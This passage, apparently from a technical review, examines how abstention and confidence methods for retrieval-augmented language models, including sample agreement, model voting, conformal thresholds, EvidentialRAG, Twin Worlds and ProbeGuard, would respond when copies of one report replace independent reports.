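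So the samples are testimony from one witness under repeated questioning. Repeated questioning can expose a witness who is improvising, but it can't corroborate the testimony as a second witness could. Ghosh and colleagues say that a claim's presence in many responses doesn't guarantee its accuracy. If the prompt contained five copied pages, the claim would appear in the samples as consistently as it would with five independent pages, and the method would keep it in both cases.

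### Asking several models

Different models learn from overlapping text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Moon found an indirect sign of this after training OLMo 3 to abstain. The trained model chose which questions to answer no better than a rule based on how accurately other models had answered them. That would be surprising if models failed on unrelated questions.

A small amount of shared error makes unanimous answers much less reliable. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, only 1.5% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Now suppose that 10% of the questions involve a misconception that all three share, and that on the rest each model errs independently one time in nine. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but 13.8% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

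Adding models makes this worse. With ten such models, 26.5% of the unanimous answers are wrong, because the models always agree when they share a misconception but seldom all agree when their errors are independent.

Some voting rules estimate each model's accuracy and its correlation with the others, and weight the votes accordingly. These rules can reduce the effect of errors that the models learned in training, but they can't correct an error in the pages that every model reads. If all the models repeat a claim from five copied pages, the vote is unanimous and doesn't show where the pages came from.

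A panel could still help if the system compared probabilities instead of counting votes. Judging by their weightings in Shao and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 would give a claim backed by six agreeing reports copied from two sources a probability of about 0.78, and Claude Haiku 5.5 would give it about 0.97. Both would vote yes, but the gap between their probabilities would be a reason to check for copies.

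### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods use a set of questions with known answers to choose a cut-off that limits errors. Wang and colleagues use a related procedure called Learn-then-Test. The developer sets a maximum error rate α and tries several cut-offs on the calibration questions. If a cut-off would release *n* answers, *E* of them wrong, the procedure calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were α:

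p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

For example, if 7 of 100 released answers are wrong and α is 0.15, then *p* is 0.012. The procedure accepts a cut-off only if *p* is small enough after allowing for the number of cut-offs tried. It then uses the accepted cut-off that answers the most questions. With this method, the system answered 55.3% of the MedQA questions with unanimous answers, and its error rate was 9.0%, below the 15% limit.

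The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, since a poor score only makes the system answer fewer questions. But it requires future questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Terven and colleagues point out that a different method, conformal abstention, limits the probability of releasing a wrong answer across all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answered 10% of questions and got half of those answers wrong would meet a 5% limit.

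Copies can invalidate the guarantee even if the system doesn't change. The earlier system met copied pages on 5% of its questions. If its developer calibrates it on 2,000 questions with the same share of copied pages, about 167 answers will be wrong, which is few enough to certify an error rate of at most 10% (*p* < 0.01). If the share of questions with copied pages later doubles, the error rate will exceed 10%.

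Before that change, the guarantee would hold even if the system was wrong on most of the questions with copied pages, because the guarantee covers only the average. Calibrating separately for different groups helps. Wang and colleagues do this for unanimous and contested answers. When they pooled the calibration questions from two medical datasets, no cut-off passed. A developer could also calibrate separately for pages known to share a root. With an error rate of 63%, that group would almost certainly have no acceptable cut-off, so the system would abstain on it. But the system would first have to recognise the copies.

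### Training a model to abstain

Terven and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-14B to decide when to abstain, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for wrong ones and nothing for "IDK" ("I don't know"). None of their four versions produced consistent gains. They also trained a separate component to decide which answers to release. It did better, but its only inputs are the question and the proposed answer, so replacing the documents could affect its score only by changing the answer.

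Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient cut-off that Moon hadn't used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". Training at four cut-offs instead of two made the model's decisions far more consistent, but the added sentence had the same effect.

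A developer could train a model by showing it the same claim with independent reports and with copies of one report, and rewarding it for abstaining only on the copies. Moon's results suggest that the model might learn a superficial cue, such as repeated wording, instead of tracing the sources. The test questions would therefore need to include reworded copies and independent reports with similar wording.

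### Search makes models abstain less

Most of these experiments used no retrieved documents, which can themselves affect how often a model abstains. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. But they abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. (The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are relative changes.)

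The retrieved documents seem to explain much of this. When all the documents for an unanswerable question supported some answer, six of the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time. When all the documents indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Documents indicating no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved, perhaps because people write more about what is known than about what isn't.

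The researchers grouped questions by what the search returned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the balance of documents does affect abstention, copies of a misleading page would make a model abstain less by outnumbering the pages that express doubt.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and supplied passages with different amounts of evidence, usually together with the model's earlier wrong answer. The table shows how often each model abstained.

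| Model | On topic, no evidence selected | Partial evidence, answer missing | Correct answer included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the models except Nemotron often noticed when the answer was missing. That ability doesn't help them notice when five copies of one report replace five independent reports, because both sets contain an answer.

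### Adding up the evidence in each passage

EvidentialRAG was designed for retrieved passages that may conflict. In Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, a small model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score *e* of zero or more. With *M* candidates, the passage's belief in answer *j* and its remaining uncertainty are

bⱼ = eⱼ/(Σe + M)

u = M/(Σe + M)

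The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The system combines the passages one at a time. When two passages support the same answer, it multiplies their uncertainties and assigns the rest to that answer. When they conflict, it converts 60% of the conflict into uncertainty. It answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, abstains if it is 0.65 or more, and otherwise describes the disagreement.

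On deliberately ambiguous questions, the system made unsupported or contradicted claims in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for the best competing system. Its calibration error was 0.122, compared with 0.154. The paper also reports an F1 score of 71.5 for the system's refusals, but this figure is wrong or was calculated some other way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of refusals that were justified) and recall (the share of cases needing a refusal in which the system refused), so the reported precision of 72.5 and recall of 68.3 give 70.3. Averaging over the three runs can't explain the difference, because it could only make the mean F1 lower than 70.3. The competing systems' figures are consistent, and 70.3 would still be the best score.

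Suppose each page about the resignation gets an evidence score of 1.33 for a resignation and 0 for staying. Its belief is 0.4 and its uncertainty is 0.6, which the system treats as an expected probability of 0.7. Five agreeing pages have a combined uncertainty of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, and a belief of 0.92. The system would answer directly both before and after the swap, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the pages came from.

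Four copies would outweigh even a separate denial. The correct probability of the resignation is 0.20, but the system's belief in it would be 0.65 if the system read the denial last and 0.76 if it read the denial first. In both cases, the uncertainty would be low enough for a direct answer.

The system also merges paraphrases of the same answer, so rewritten copies count in full. Hossain and colleagues leave using provenance to future work. If the system combined only one passage from each root, its uncertainty for five copies would stay at 0.6, and it would not answer directly.

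### Changing the names in the documents

Nguyen and colleagues' Twin Worlds method tests whether a model's answer comes from the documents. Suppose a user asks who resigned, and the documents name Anna Berg. A program replaces the names in the question and the documents with invented ones, so that Anna Berg becomes Elian Voss. A model that relies on the documents should now answer "Elian Voss". The program makes three such versions, restores the real names in the answers, and abstains unless at least two of the three match the original answer.

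The researchers tested Twin Worlds on 200 unanswerable questions, selected because a model's samples agreed and a separate check scored the documents as sufficient. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, while a method based on agreement among samples abstained on 9%. The second figure was almost certain to be low because the questions were selected for agreement among samples. The 71% is more informative because it shows that Twin Worlds can catch unsupported answers that sampling misses.

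It would not catch copies, though, because renaming Anna Berg changes five copies as consistently as five independent reports, and the model's answer should change to match in both cases. A false story also supports its answer as well as a true one. Renaming could remove a useful clue, because the program also replaces the names of organisations. A model might detect that all five pages credit the same invented organisation but not identify it as a news agency.

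### Challenging a unanimous answer

Wang and colleagues' own method, ProbeGuard, uses information about how the samples came to agree. If the samples disagreed at first, it uses the record of the later rounds, including how long a minority answer survived. One recorded signal is the share of newly retrieved documents that have appeared before. But the system identifies documents by label, so a reprint with its own label would count as new.

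If the samples agreed from the start, ProbeGuard compares the reasons they gave. It assumes that samples based on real knowledge will give the same reason, while samples that share an error will each invent their own. On MedQA, this comparison scored only 0.587 at separating right from wrong unanimous answers. Retrieved copies might move the agreement score in the wrong direction. Every sample could cite the same copied story, while independent pages would offer more varied reasons, so replacing independent pages with copies could raise the score.

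ProbeGuard also searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, shows it to the model, and asks the model to answer eight more times. Across three medical datasets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without showing it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, so the retrieved text seems to have caused the changes.

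A changed answer is still weak evidence of a mistake. In a version with neutral instructions, 12.0% of the wrong answers on MedQA changed (about 12 of 100), as did 3.6% of the right ones (about 23 of 646), so about two thirds of the answers that changed had been right.

This search could in principle distinguish copies from independent reports. Suppose a resignation starts out as likely as not, every source has a reliability of 0.7, and the search finds two independent denials. Five independent reports of the resignation would still leave its probability at 0.93, but five copies of one report would leave it at 0.30. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore change its answer only if the reports were copies. A model that counted every copy as an independent report would keep its answer in both cases. If the search found no denials, any model would keep its answer in both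 cases.

### Results of the swap

The table gives the likely effect of replacing five independent reports with five copies. "Analysis" means that the answer follows from how the method works and that no experiment has confirmed it.

| Method | What it measures | Would confidence fall? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, with sources and correlations in the prompt | The model's own estimate | Yes for Claude Opus 5.5, hardly for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Experiment with three reports per source |
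| Token-level confidence | Probability of the answer's words | Probably little in small models | Analysis, based on an experiment with split documents |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of one model's answers | Only if the model already discounts copies | Analysis |
| Consensus Graphs | Text shared by one model's responses | No | Analysis |
| Vote among models | Number of models that agree | Only if some models discount copies | Analysis |
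| Conformal threshold | Any confidence score | Only if the underlying score falls | Analysis |
| Trained answer selector | The question and the proposed answer | No, unless the answer changes | Analysis |
| EvidentialRAG | Combined evidence from passages | No, it stays at 0.92 | Analysis |
| Twin Worlds | Whether the answer follows changed names | No | Analysis |
| ProbeGuard, comparison of reasons | Whether the samples' reasons match | No, and it might rise | Analysis |
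| ProbeGuard, search for opposing evidence | Whether the answer survives a challenge | Possibly, if the search finds denials and the model discounts copies | Analysis |
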